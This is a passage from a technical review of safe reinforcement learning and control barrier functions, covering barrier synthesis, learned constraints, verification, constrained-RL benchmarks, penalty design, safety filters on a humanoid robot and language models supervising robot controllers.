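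The usual solvers store V on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond a handful of dimensions. Qadri and colleagues needed 200 × 200 × 200 points, or 8 million, for a car described only by its position and heading. At the same resolution, a six-variable model of a quadrotor would need 64 trillion points, which is 256 terabytes at four bytes each. A vehicle model with 12 variables would need a trillion points even with 10 values per variable.

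Stopping the calculation early is also unsafe. After one sweep, positions 2 and 3 still have values of zero or more, although both are doomed. He and colleagues avoid this by starting from a small but valid barrier function instead of the margin m. Each sweep then produces another valid barrier function, and the safe set never shrinks. For the cart, the calculation could start with position 4 alone, where holding is known to work. One sweep would then add position 5, because the cart can roll from there to 4.

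A neural network can replace the grid, and reinforcement learning can train it to satisfy the update equation, but the equation can have several solutions. Holding at position 4 leads back to position 4, so both V(4) = 1 and the correct V(4) = 3 satisfy it. In their work on model-free control, He and colleagues prove that any exact solution with at least one safe state is still a valid barrier, though its safe set may be too small. They add a term to the training objective that favours the solution with the largest safe set. They also note that learning algorithms may not converge, because the equation has no discount factor. Adding one helps convergence but changes the problem the network solves.

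### Sum-of-squares synthesis

For systems with polynomial dynamics, a computer can search for a barrier function and a proof of its validity at the same time. The method relies on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative.

Take again the unstable system ẋ = x + u with actions between −1 and 1, whose viability kernel is the range from −1 to 1. Choose the controller u = −2x and the candidate h = 0.25 − x², which is non-negative for x between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller stays within its limits there. The rate of change of h is ḣ = −2x(x − 2x) = 2x², so with α = 1

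ḣ + h = x² + 0.5².

This is a sum of squares, so the barrier condition holds everywhere in the set. The certified range is only half the kernel. The gentler controller u = −1.25x works from −0.8 to 0.8 with α = 0.5.

The computer searches for the coefficients by convex optimisation, in which every local optimum is a global one. The problem grows more slowly than a grid as state variables are added, but it still becomes large. For polynomials of degree 8, the search involves a matrix with 35 rows for three state variables and 1,820 for twelve. The search can also fail even when a barrier exists, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

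*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses the technique to compute a set of states and a controller that keeps the system within given limits, taking bounds on the action into account. A filter with a backup policy needs such a pair, which is harder to find for most machines than for a car that can stop.

### Training a neural barrier

A network that represents h needs examples of safe and unsafe states. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a typical loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. It has three terms, each with its own weight:

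- for each safe state, max(0, ε₁ − h(x));
- for each unsafe state, max(0, ε₂ + h(x));
- for each safe state with a recorded safe action u, max(0, ε₃ − ḣ(x, u) − αh(x)).

The ε's are small margins. If ε₁ is 0.1, a safe state with h = 0.3 adds nothing to the loss, while one with h = −0.2 adds 0.3. The third term penalises the network wherever a recorded safe action violates the barrier condition.

That last requirement is stricter than the definition, which only needs *some* action to satisfy the condition. Suppose the car is 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second and the data contain gentle braking at 1 m/s². This is safe for now because the car can still brake harder later. But h falls at 8 metres per second, and with h = 5 metres and α = 1 the condition allows at most 5. The correct barrier function therefore has a positive loss, and training may move the network away from it. Setting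 α above 1.6 removes the conflict in this state.

The labels also have to separate states where the agent can still stay safe from states where failure is unavoidable. Suppose the data label a car as safe when it is 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second, too fast to stop in time. No network can then satisfy all three terms along the car's path. If h started at zero or more and always met the barrier condition, the theorem would imply that the car never hits the wall, which contradicts the fact that it must.

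Even with a loss of zero, the network could violate the condition at states outside the training data, including states between two training examples. A filter that relied on the network at such a state might have no allowed action.

### Turning a value function into a barrier

Reinforcement learning already trains networks that predict future reward, so a designer can choose a reward that makes the prediction a barrier function. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step that does not end in failure and 0 for failure, which ends the run.

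With a discount factor γ, the best possible total from a viable state is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). From a doomed state that must fail within k steps, it is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 and no doomed state can delay failure beyond H = 10 steps, viable states have a value of 100 and all others have at most 9.6. Any threshold R between these numbers separates them, so

h(x) = V(x) − R

is a barrier function. Some action always leads from a viable state to another viable one, where the value is again 100.

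The theorem thus needs an upper limit on the time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring, as does the theorem on finite penalties. The exact h also has the same value, 100 − R, in every viable state, so it does not make the filter act early, and the agent can go right up to the edge of the kernel.

A trained network only approximates V. If its error is below ε in every state, doomed states have estimates below 9.6 + ε and viable ones have estimates above 100 − ε. A threshold still fits between them as long as

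ε < γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)),

which is about 45 in this example. Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive, but it shrinks quickly as H grows. With the same discount factor, the permitted error is about 18 if failure can take 100 steps and 0.33 if it can take 500.

The bound also assumes that h may fall to zero in one step. Tan and colleagues used R = 50 in their experiments and let h fall by at most 10 per cent per step. For those settings, their theorem permits an error ε of only about 2.6. This ε is the largest error anywhere in the state space, whereas training reduces the average error on the states the agent visits, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the bound holds.

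The method was tested on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for up to 500 steps. Each learned barrier was measured by its *validity*, the share of sampled states in which the barrier conditions hold, and its *coverage*, the share of states that it classifies as safe.

A standard network balanced the pole for an average of 493 steps when it chose the actions itself, but it was a poor barrier function, with a validity of only 48 per cent. When it filtered random actions, the pole stayed up for about 9 steps. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values, from 0 to 100, raised validity to 75 per cent and the filtered run to 21 steps. Good performance on a task evidently does not show that a network is a good barrier function, because a skilled agent rarely visits the states in which a filter has to intervene.

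The agent never visits most failed states, because each run ends at the first failure. Tan and colleagues therefore also trained the network to output zero on randomly chosen failed states. When they combined this with the bounded output and varied starting positions, validity approached 100 per cent, but even the best barrier did not prevent every failure in 100 filtered runs.

They also trained barriers for three simulated walking robots from recorded data. Data from random actions gave the best results on two of the three, ahead of data from skilled robots. This fits the CartPole result, since the filter had to handle random actions, and recordings of skilled robots contain few of the states that random actions produce.

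### Constraints learned from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the failure set. For example, whether an off-road vehicle will roll over depends on slope, speed and surface in ways that are hard to specify. *Inverse constraint learning* infers the constraint from the behaviour of an expert who avoids failure states. It assumes that the expert's reward is known and looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not.

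The algorithm first trains a policy on the reward alone. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. It forbids the states the classifier attributes to the policy, trains a new policy that has to avoid them, and repeats the process.

It would be natural to expect the result to be the failure set. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the algorithm recovers the failed and doomed states together. In the proof, the best classifier assigns each state the cost

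c(x) = log(ρ_policy(x)/ρ_expert(x)),

where ρ is how often each visits the state. The cost is infinite where the expert never goes. An expert who never fails cannot enter a doomed state, because failure would follow. Forbidding doomed states therefore doesn't change the expert's behaviour, and demonstrations can't reveal which of the two rules the expert had in mind.

The learned constraint is thus an infinite-cost region that already includes the states from which failure is unavoidable. However, the theorem assumes that the expert sometimes visits every viable state, which rarely happens in real demonstrations. The forbidden region therefore also includes states that the expert could have visited safely but never did.

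Qadri and colleagues compared the learned constraint with a reachability calculation for a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They trained on about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car, one with more than twice the other's control over speed and steering. The learned regions resembled the computed ones, and the less agile car had the larger region. The agile car's region nearly matched the obstacle, which may explain why earlier experiments with agile systems seemed to recover the failure set.

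This dependence on the dynamics limits reuse of the learned constraint. If the demonstrations come from a truck that brakes at 2.5 m/s², the constraint forbids gaps below 20 metres at 10 metres per second. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs only 10 metres, so the constraint would make it needlessly cautious. The truck could use a constraint learned from the car only if it planned ahead, because that constraint allows a gap of 15 metres at the same speed, which is too short for the truck to stop. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several systems and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid, which should approximate the failure set.

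Yang and Sibai use a learned constraint to label states and then train a neural barrier on those labels. The table compares the result with barriers trained on correct labels.

| Simulated system | State variables | Collisions with learned labels | Collisions with correct labels | Runs that reached the goal with learned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 2 | 0% | 0% | 80.6% |
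| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% |

For the quadrotor, the labels account for most of the collisions. These results use a shortcut that trains the barrier only in the final round. Retraining it in every round reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9.3 per cent and took about a quarter longer. With either method, the quadrotor crashed far less often than with earlier ways of learning barriers from demonstrations, which led to crashes in more than 60 per cent of runs. But it still collided in about one run in ten or one in six, so neither method comes close to enforcing a hard constraint.

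### Constraints written by language models

A person can also describe a constraint in words and have a language model translate it. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated car that must stay in its lane on roads with unknown grip. In the main experiments, the language model sets a few parameters, including the largest permitted distance from the centre of the lane. In a further test, it writes the function φ that defines the safe set.

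The prompt requires φ to be non-negative at the centre of the lane and zero or less at the limit on either side. A useless function can easily pass these checks. For example, exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1, where e is the distance from the centre and e_max is the limit, is zero at the centre and negative everywhere else, so it passes but allows the car no deviation. More capable language models wrote valid functions more often.

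A valid φ still isn't a barrier function, because it describes where the car may be and ignores whether the car can stay there. Wang and colleagues report that using their standard φ directly as a barrier leaves the filter without an allowed action. They instead estimate Ψ, the probability that the car stays in the safe set for a fixed time ahead, and apply the barrier condition to that probability:

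(expected next Ψ − Ψ)/Δt ≥ −a(Ψ − 0.9).

Here Δt is the length of a step, a is a constant between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is the chosen target. If Ψ is 0.96, a is 1 and a step lasts 0.2 seconds, the expected probability may fall by at most 0.012 in the next step. If Ψ is 0.9, the expected probability must not fall.

Ψ depends only on where φ is non-negative, so two functions with the same safe set produce the same driving. Four functions written by a language model did produce identical paths. This division of labour is sensible because the language model has to describe only the permitted states, and the vehicle model accounts for the rest.

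The theorem guarantees that the expected Ψ stays at 0.9 or above if it starts there and the filter always finds an action. This is a loose limit on risk over longer periods. In one experiment the probability covered only the next 7.5 seconds, and a 10 per cent risk in every such period would compound to about 92 per cent within three minutes.

In simulations on icy roads, the car performed much better than the guarantee requires. With five language models, it was within 3 metres of the lane's centre 96 to 100 per cent of the time, whether the user asked for aggressive or cautious driving. Two other controllers kept it there 39 to 72 per cent of the time. When users wrongly said that the road was dry, the car was within that distance 94 to 100 per cent of the time on the first run and 100 per cent on the second, after the language model had received data from the first.

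### Checking a finished barrier

A computed or learned candidate h has to meet two conditions. No failed state may have h ≥ 0, and every state with h ≥ 0 must have an action that satisfies the barrier condition. The second is easier to check than it looks if the dynamics are linear in the action and each component uᵢ lies between −ūᵢ and ūᵢ. The most helpful action is then always at the limits, so the condition becomes

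L_f h + Σ |(L_g h)ᵢ|·ūᵢ + αh ≥ 0,

which contains only the state. For the car at 15 metres and 10 metres per second, it gives −10 + 2 × 5 + 5 = 5, so an allowed action exists. The checks differ in how they establish this for the infinitely many other states.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver | The conditions hold in every state of the region | Slow for nonlinear functions and large networks |
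| Linear bounds, with branch and bound | The same | Many subdivisions if the margin is thin or there are many variables |
| Grid of samples with a Lipschitz bound | The same, if the bound is correct | Number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Random samples | Few states violate the conditions, at a stated confidence | Cannot exclude rare violations |
| Conformal prediction | A new run probably stays below a calculated error | New runs must resemble the calibration runs |

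A *satisfiability solver* searches for a state that violates the conditions. If it proves that none exists, the barrier is valid throughout the region. If it finds one, the designer can add the counterexample to the training data, retrain the network and check again. He and colleagues list this loop of training and verification among the main ways to obtain a neural barrier, but warn that the resulting safe set can be much smaller than the kernel.

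*Bound propagation* avoids the search by calculating a lower limit for the condition over a whole box of states. Suppose the condition is x² − x + 0.3 > 0 for x between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0.05, but treating each term separately gives a limit of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to prove the condition. *Branch and bound* splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts that remain undecided. This example needs 21 parts if they are equal in size. Linear bounds can need far fewer. Here, x² is never below its tangent x − 0.25, so the whole expression is at least 0.05, which proves the condition without splitting the box.

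*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds to both the network and the dynamics and accounts for the available actions. On its benchmarks, the method outperforms existing tools based on satisfiability solvers and handles significantly larger networks. It is the most promising exact check for neural barriers, but handling larger networks does not necessarily mean handling systems with more state variables, because each extra variable adds another direction in which the boxes may need splitting.

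With a Lipschitz bound, checking the condition at finitely many points can prove that it holds everywhere. For example, suppose each state variable is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the left-hand side of the condition changes by at most 0.1 when no variable changes by more than 0.01. If the left-hand side is at least 0.1 at every point of a grid with 50 values per variable, it is non-negative everywhere. The grid has 125,000 points for three variables, about 16 billion for six, and more than 10²⁰ for twelve. The Lipschitz bound must also be proved.

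Random sampling scales better because the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of variables. If 10,000 independently drawn states all satisfy the conditions, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 0.03 per cent of states violate them. But an agent passes through many states, and if each step of a 500-step run had an independent 0.03 per cent chance of reaching a bad state, about 14 per cent of runs would reach one. The real figure could be higher, because the agent doesn't visit states at random and a filter often holds it near the boundary. Tan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures in CartPole to their use of samples to measure validity.

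*Conformal prediction* instead gives a probabilistic bound on the largest error in a whole run. An engineer records the largest error in each of 99 calibration runs. A new run then has at least a 95 per cent chance of an error no larger than the 95th smallest of these. This requires no model of the dynamics, but the new run has to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Retraining the policy or changing the filter can break this assumption, so the engineer would have to calibrate again.

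### The written set and the intended one

Even an exact proof applies only to the dynamics and the failure set that someone wrote down. Yang and Sibai define failure for their quadrotor as touching the ground, so a perfect barrier for that failure set would allow it to fly into a tree or a person. A better solver or a larger network cannot correct this omission, because the proof is already valid for the failure set as written.

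Learned constraints can also be too strict. If drivers avoid a road because it is ugly and the assumed reward covers only travel time, inverse constraint learning cannot distinguish their taste from a safety rule and will forbid the road.

With verbal instructions, the user may also change the safe set without realising it. The language model in the lane-keeping experiments can set the permitted deviation to 3, 5 or 10 metres, and its prompt recommends larger values for aggressive driving. A motorway lane is typically about 3.5 metres wide, so at the largest setting the certificate would count a car as safe even when it was well outside its lane. A constraint isn't a veto if a request for sportier driving can loosen it, however rigorous the mathematics that enforces it. A designer who wants a veto has to fix the outer limit beforehand and let the language model choose only stricter limits.

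## Training experiments in simulation and on robots

The theorems about barriers and penalties don't establish how well a neural network learns to respect a constraint. Most training experiments use a cost limit that permits some violations in every run. When researchers lower the limit to zero, current methods still violate it often on harder tasks. Policies with a safety filter violate the limit much less often, but a policy trained with a filter can fail more often than one trained without it once the filter is removed.

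### Benchmarks with a cost limit

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that the difficulty of simulating the real world, including people, would push training onto real robots, where mistakes made while learning do real harm. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019) with the paper, a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents satisfy constraints during training. In a typical task, a robot earns reward for progress toward goals and incurs a separate cost for contact with hazards.

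Experiments usually limit the average cost to 25 per episode. If each step inside a hazard costs 1, a robot that spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode is still within the limit.

Many methods enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price λ per unit of cost that the algorithm adjusts during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d)),

where J is the average cost per episode, d is the limit and η is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. *Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) instead looks, at each update, for the policy with the highest reward among slightly changed policies that meet the limit. If none of them meets it, CPO reduces the cost and ignores the reward.

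*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, compares algorithms on 40 navigation tasks and 6 tasks with speed limits. In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues moved such simulations onto graphics processors, which raised the peak number of steps per second by a factor of 25 to 180. They trained seven constrained methods and one unconstrained method on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps each. The table shows the share of tasks on which each method's final policy stayed within the limit of 25, and how often that policy had the highest reward among those within the limit.

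| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 of 24 |
| Fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Lagrangian with a PID controller | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
| P3O, penalty that rises after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS, limited policy changes | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
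| CRPO, alternates between reward and cost | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the most reliable but earned little reward. The fixed penalty, which subtracts the cost from the reward, was good enough for most easy tasks but few hard ones. Sauté RL, which in practice replaces its infinite cost for exceeding the safety budget with a finite one, had the worst record of the constrained methods. It behaved much like the unconstrained agent in six of the eight tasks.

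These rankings depend on the benchmark and on settings unrelated to safety. In *HASARD* (2025), where agents learn from images, the PID version consistently met the limits and most often beat the other methods, while the plain Lagrangian method fluctuated around the limits. On one CRAX task, Tomilin and colleagues raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81 by changing one setting that limits how much the policy can change per update. Costs stayed near the limit under most settings of the Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS, so the safety results depended less on the settings than the reward results did.

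### A limit of zero

A veto corresponds to a limit of zero. *GUARD* (2023) reports that CPO and Lagrangian methods had trouble eliminating violations even with this limit. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) ran a larger test in *SB-TRPO*, comparing a new method with ten earlier ones on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs for each. They measured the share of episodes without violations and a "safe reward" that counts every episode with a violation as zero. The table shows some of the methods on an easier task, in which a car has to circle inside a boundary, and a harder one, in which a robot has to reach goals among hazards.

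| Method | Circle: episodes without violation | Circle: safe reward | Goal: episodes without violation | Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 0.54 | 88% | −2.2 |
| FOCOPS | 96% | 8.1 | 34% | 2.2 |

On the harder task, the methods that violated the constraint in the fewest episodes had negative rewards, so they were safer mainly because their agents had stopped pursuing the goal. These methods still violated the constraint in about one episode in eight.

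Lagrangian methods work poorly when the cost limit d is zero, because J − d can never be negative and so the multiplier can rise but never fall. For example, if the average cost J is 20 and the step size η is 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update with a limit of 25. With a limit of zero, it rises by 0.2 and keeps rising until the violations stop completely. Wagner and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, since a low one permits unsafe behaviour and a high one can make the agent permanently too cautious.

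CPO has a different problem. In a small example, an agent can enter a second state where one action is safe and leads to a reward, and another risks a cost. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. But an untrained agent sometimes takes the risky action, so entering less often reduces the cost, and CPO never makes entry more likely than it was at the start. If the agent initially enters half the time, it can never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

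SB-TRPO instead lets the agent learn the safe action. At each update it calculates the small policy change that would reduce the cost most, then requires only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Suppose the best change for cost lowers it by 2 and the best change for reward raises the cost by 1. With β = 0.75, the update has to lower the cost by 1.5, so it mixes five parts of the first change with one part of the second. For finite problems, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward possible at that cost. The version they trained uses estimated gradients, and they recommend pairing it with safeguards at deployment.

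A learned policy can be unsafe even when no reward conflicts with safety. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) reports a Safety Gym task on which training on the cost alone didn't produce a safe policy. Later results on a similar task are better (CPO reached an average cost of 9.3 in tests by Wagner and colleagues), so the training methods of the time were probably part of the problem. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to two problems that affect all methods, the rarity of costs and the noise in gradients estimated from a limited number of episodes.

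### Why large penalties slow learning

Once a penalty exceeds the threshold from the penalty theorem, increasing it further does not change the optimal policy, but it does affect training. The value function, which predicts future reward, drops steeply between safe states and states from which failure is unavoidable, sometimes within a single step. A neural network tends to smooth this drop, which distorts its estimates on both sides.

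The critic, the network that estimates these values, also becomes less stable. It usually learns by reducing squared errors, so each example affects the update in proportion to its error. In a batch of 256 examples, one failure with an error of 1,000 has almost four times the effect of the other 255 combined if their errors are all 1. Each rare failure can therefore undo part of what the network has learned about ordinary states.

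Large penalties also discourage exploration. Suppose a short route past a hazard would earn an extra reward of 1, but the agent still fails on 2 per cent of attempts. If the penalty for failure is above 50, trying the route is worse on average than staying away. The agent then gets no practice near the hazard, even if a skilled agent could pass it safely every time.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A random action replaces the one the agent chose a quarter of the time. They varied the penalty for lava between 0 and 5 and averaged each result over 70 runs. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones made training take longer.

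### Two formulas for the penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, set the penalty from the range of rewards and the longest time H between failure becoming unavoidable and failure itself. In their version, a failed agent stays in the failed state forever and loses C at every step. An optimal agent with deterministic dynamics stays safe if

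C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C has to exceed 0.106. Applying that penalty at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6, so the formula doesn't require the huge penalties that disrupt training.

The SMBPO algorithm learns several models of the dynamics from experience. It repeatedly starts from a state the agent has visited, simulates ten steps with the models, and trains on both the simulated and real results. This lets the agent learn about an unavoidable crash without crashing first. After each episode, the algorithm recalculates C from the rewards seen so far.

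Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots. Three must not fall over, and the fourth must not touch the ground with its head. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have rewarded safety indirectly. Over five runs per task, SMBPO obtained at least as much reward as four model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. A model-based agent without the penalty learned about as quickly as SMBPO but violated the constraint more often. In a separate sweep, increasing the penalty C reduced violations but slowed the growth of the reward.

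The experiments differ from the safety proof in one respect. The proof assumes that the set of predicted next states always includes the true one, and it uses the worst prediction to value each action. The algorithm in the experiments uses the average prediction instead, because using the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore.

Their sketch for random dynamics has a more basic problem. It classifies an action as unsafe if its lowest possible risk of failure is at least p, and assumes that failure follows within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, the condition on the penalty can hold only if q·γ^H exceeds p. But they observe in the same appendix that q cannot exceed p, so no positive penalty satisfies the condition.

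Nangue Tasse and colleagues base their penalty on how long an episode can last and how much the agent's choices affect its safety. The reward for an unsafe state has to be below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/C}.

Here D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode under any policy that eventually ends it. C, distinct from the penalty C above, is in effect the smallest difference in the probability of staying safe between two policies that are not equally safe. If the goal is two steps away, an unsafe exit is one step away, and every step costs 1, the agent takes the exit unless entering it costs more than 2. In a more random environment C is smaller, and the penalty grows without limit as C approaches zero.

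The formula can give a penalty far larger than necessary. Take an open five-by-five grid with the goal in one corner and lava in the opposite corner, where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +1. The goal is seven steps from a square beside the lava, so a penalty of 8 is enough. But some policies take more than 20 steps to finish, so the formula gives a penalty of more than 40. The paper's claim that no smaller penalty works is therefore wrong for this grid.

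Since D and C are hard to measure, the practical algorithm uses the gap between the highest and lowest values that the agent's network has predicted so far. The main test was a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, an unconstrained agent earned high rewards but collided often, as did a Lagrangian agent and CPO, both with a limit of zero. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the reward. In a simpler arena with one large hazard, random disturbances had little effect over five runs.

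Both papers make a good case for calculating a penalty instead of guessing it. Neither method prevents violations during training. In a random environment, the second method learns its penalty from violations, increasing it as the agent enters unsafe states.

### Where to put the filter

A designer can use a filter to correct the agent's actions during training, build the filter into the network, or add it only when the trained policy is deployed.

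*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019), by Cheng and colleagues, takes the first approach. The filter corrects the agent from the start, so even an untrained agent stays safe if the barrier function and the model are valid. However, the agent may learn to depend on the filter, as it can with a shield that passes on the reward for the replacement action. Suppose the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The filter turns a request to brake at 2.4 m/s² and a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² into the same motion, so both earn the same reward. Without the filter, the request to accelerate would drive the car towards the wall.

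BarrierNet, by Wei Xiao and colleagues, takes the second approach and makes the filter's quadratic program a layer of the network. Training can pass gradients through this layer, but the gradient has a gap. When the filter is active with a single constraint, the filtered action changes with the request according to the matrix

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²,

where a is the direction in which the constraint limits the action. The matrix is zero along a, so the network gets no information about how far its request was over the line. It can still learn other things, such as how early to brake. For the car, raising α from 1 to 1.1 relaxes the required braking from 2.5 to 2.25 m/s². The designer can let training choose α without losing the guarantee, as long as α stays positive and the other assumptions hold.

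A filter applied only at deployment does not prevent unsafe exploration during training. Because the policy is trained without the filter, it may keep outputting actions that the filter has to correct. This can make the agent slow and overly cautious, or leave it stuck at the boundary of the safe set.

All three arrangements depend on a valid barrier. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a barrier-function baseline earned little reward and had many violations on two Safety Gym tasks.

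### CBF-RL and the humanoid robot

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, try to prevent dependence on the filter by penalising the agent for needing it. During training, the usual filter corrects each requested velocity v to an allowed velocity v_safe. It has only one constraint and so needs no solver, which matters when thousands of simulated robots train at once. The agent also receives the extra reward

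r = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

The first term is negative when the requested action violates the barrier condition. The second falls from 0 towards −1 as the filter's correction gets larger. Both depend on the requested action, so the policy loses reward for an unsafe request even when the filter corrects it.

Suppose a robot is 1 metre from an obstacle, α is 1 per second, and the policy proposes approaching at 1.5 metres per second. The filter limits the speed to 1 metre per second. The first term is −0.5 and, with σ = 0.5, the second is −0.63. The navigation experiment gives their sum a weight of 100, so proposing this speed lowers the reward by about 113 points. Moving towards the goal at full speed earns 20 points per step, and a collision subtracts only 1. Almost all of the incentive to be safe therefore comes from the barrier terms, which apply before any collision.

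Because the simulation advances in steps of length Δt, Yang and colleagues prove a version of the exponential bound for discrete steps:

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k·h_0 − μ/(αΔt).

Here μ is the largest error from treating h as linear over one step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. The theorem applies to a point whose velocity the controller sets directly, and it assumes h is smooth.

In the navigation experiment, such a point has to cross a two-dimensional arena with randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of policy in 4,096 parallel simulations and tested each in 1,000 new arenas.

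| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without a filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. This is clear evidence that the policy had come to depend on the filter, and the extra reward removes most of that dependence. Training with both the filter and the extra reward raised success without a filter by only 0.8 percentage points over the extra reward alone, which could be chance in 1,000 tests. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the motion, with 91.7 per cent of runs succeeding after combined training and 87.6 per cent after training with the extra reward alone. It also prevented violations during training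 and made learning faster. Each score describes one policy, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The experiment also didn't test an ordinary policy with a filter added only at deployment.

Even with the filter on, 1 per cent of runs failed. The barrier function in this experiment is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. It has kinks where two of them are equally near, so it lacks the smoothness the theorem requires. A correction away from one obstacle can also bring the agent closer to another.

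The team then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and transferred them from simulation to the robot without further training. Each policy sets target positions for 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier function is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as cylinders. For stairs, it is the distance between the swinging foot and the vertical face of the next step.

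The real robot ran without a filter. A depth camera located the obstacles, and the robot changed its own speed to avoid them when an operator's command would have led to a collision. It climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre steps without camera information about them, and it also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. On 30-centimetre steps, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier, but got up and down with the CBF-RL policy. Yang and colleagues don't give a number of trials or a failure rate for the robot.

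They describe the policy as having internalised the constraint. The navigation results partly support this, since the actions the policy requested became much safer. But removing the filter raised its failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. The barrier theorem requires the policy to choose an allowed action in every state, so a network that does so in most situations doesn't satisfy it. Without the filter, the only evidence for safety comes from the tests, and it applies only to conditions similar to those tested.

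A designer with a usable estimate of the state would do better to train with both parts and leave the filter on. The reasons for removing it are that a real robot has limited computing power and noisy position estimates. Limited computing power is a weak reason if the filter needs only a few operations. Noise is a stronger reason, because a filter with a wrong position can make a harmful correction. But the policy receives the same noisy obstacle positions, so removing the filter doesn't solve that problem.

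### Robots that take commands from language models

A filter can also operate below a language model or a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such systems and recommends using the language model as a slow supervisor that changes goals or settings every few seconds or minutes. A fast conventional controller would move the machine, and a filter would check the commands before the machine carries them out.

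The separation is necessary partly because language models respond slowly. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a robot walking at 1 metre per second has moved two metres since the observation the answer is based on. The controller keeps using the previous setting while it waits, and also if the request fails.

Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the model as a disturbance. If the model's setting is off by δ and the controller's action changes by at most L per unit of error, the action is off by at most L·‖δ‖. For example, if a controller changes its acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of error in the target speed, an error of 2 m/s shifts the acceleration by at most 1 m/s². A robust controller can allow for such a shift. But Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, and they present the resulting stability argument as a design template rather than a theorem.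 They call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem and find that more capable models often come with weaker formal assurances.

The argument also depends on what the model controls. If the model chooses a destination, the filter can stop the robot from taking an unsafe path there. If the model sets the constraint, as in the lane-keeping experiments with a language model, the model's errors change what the filter is set to allow.

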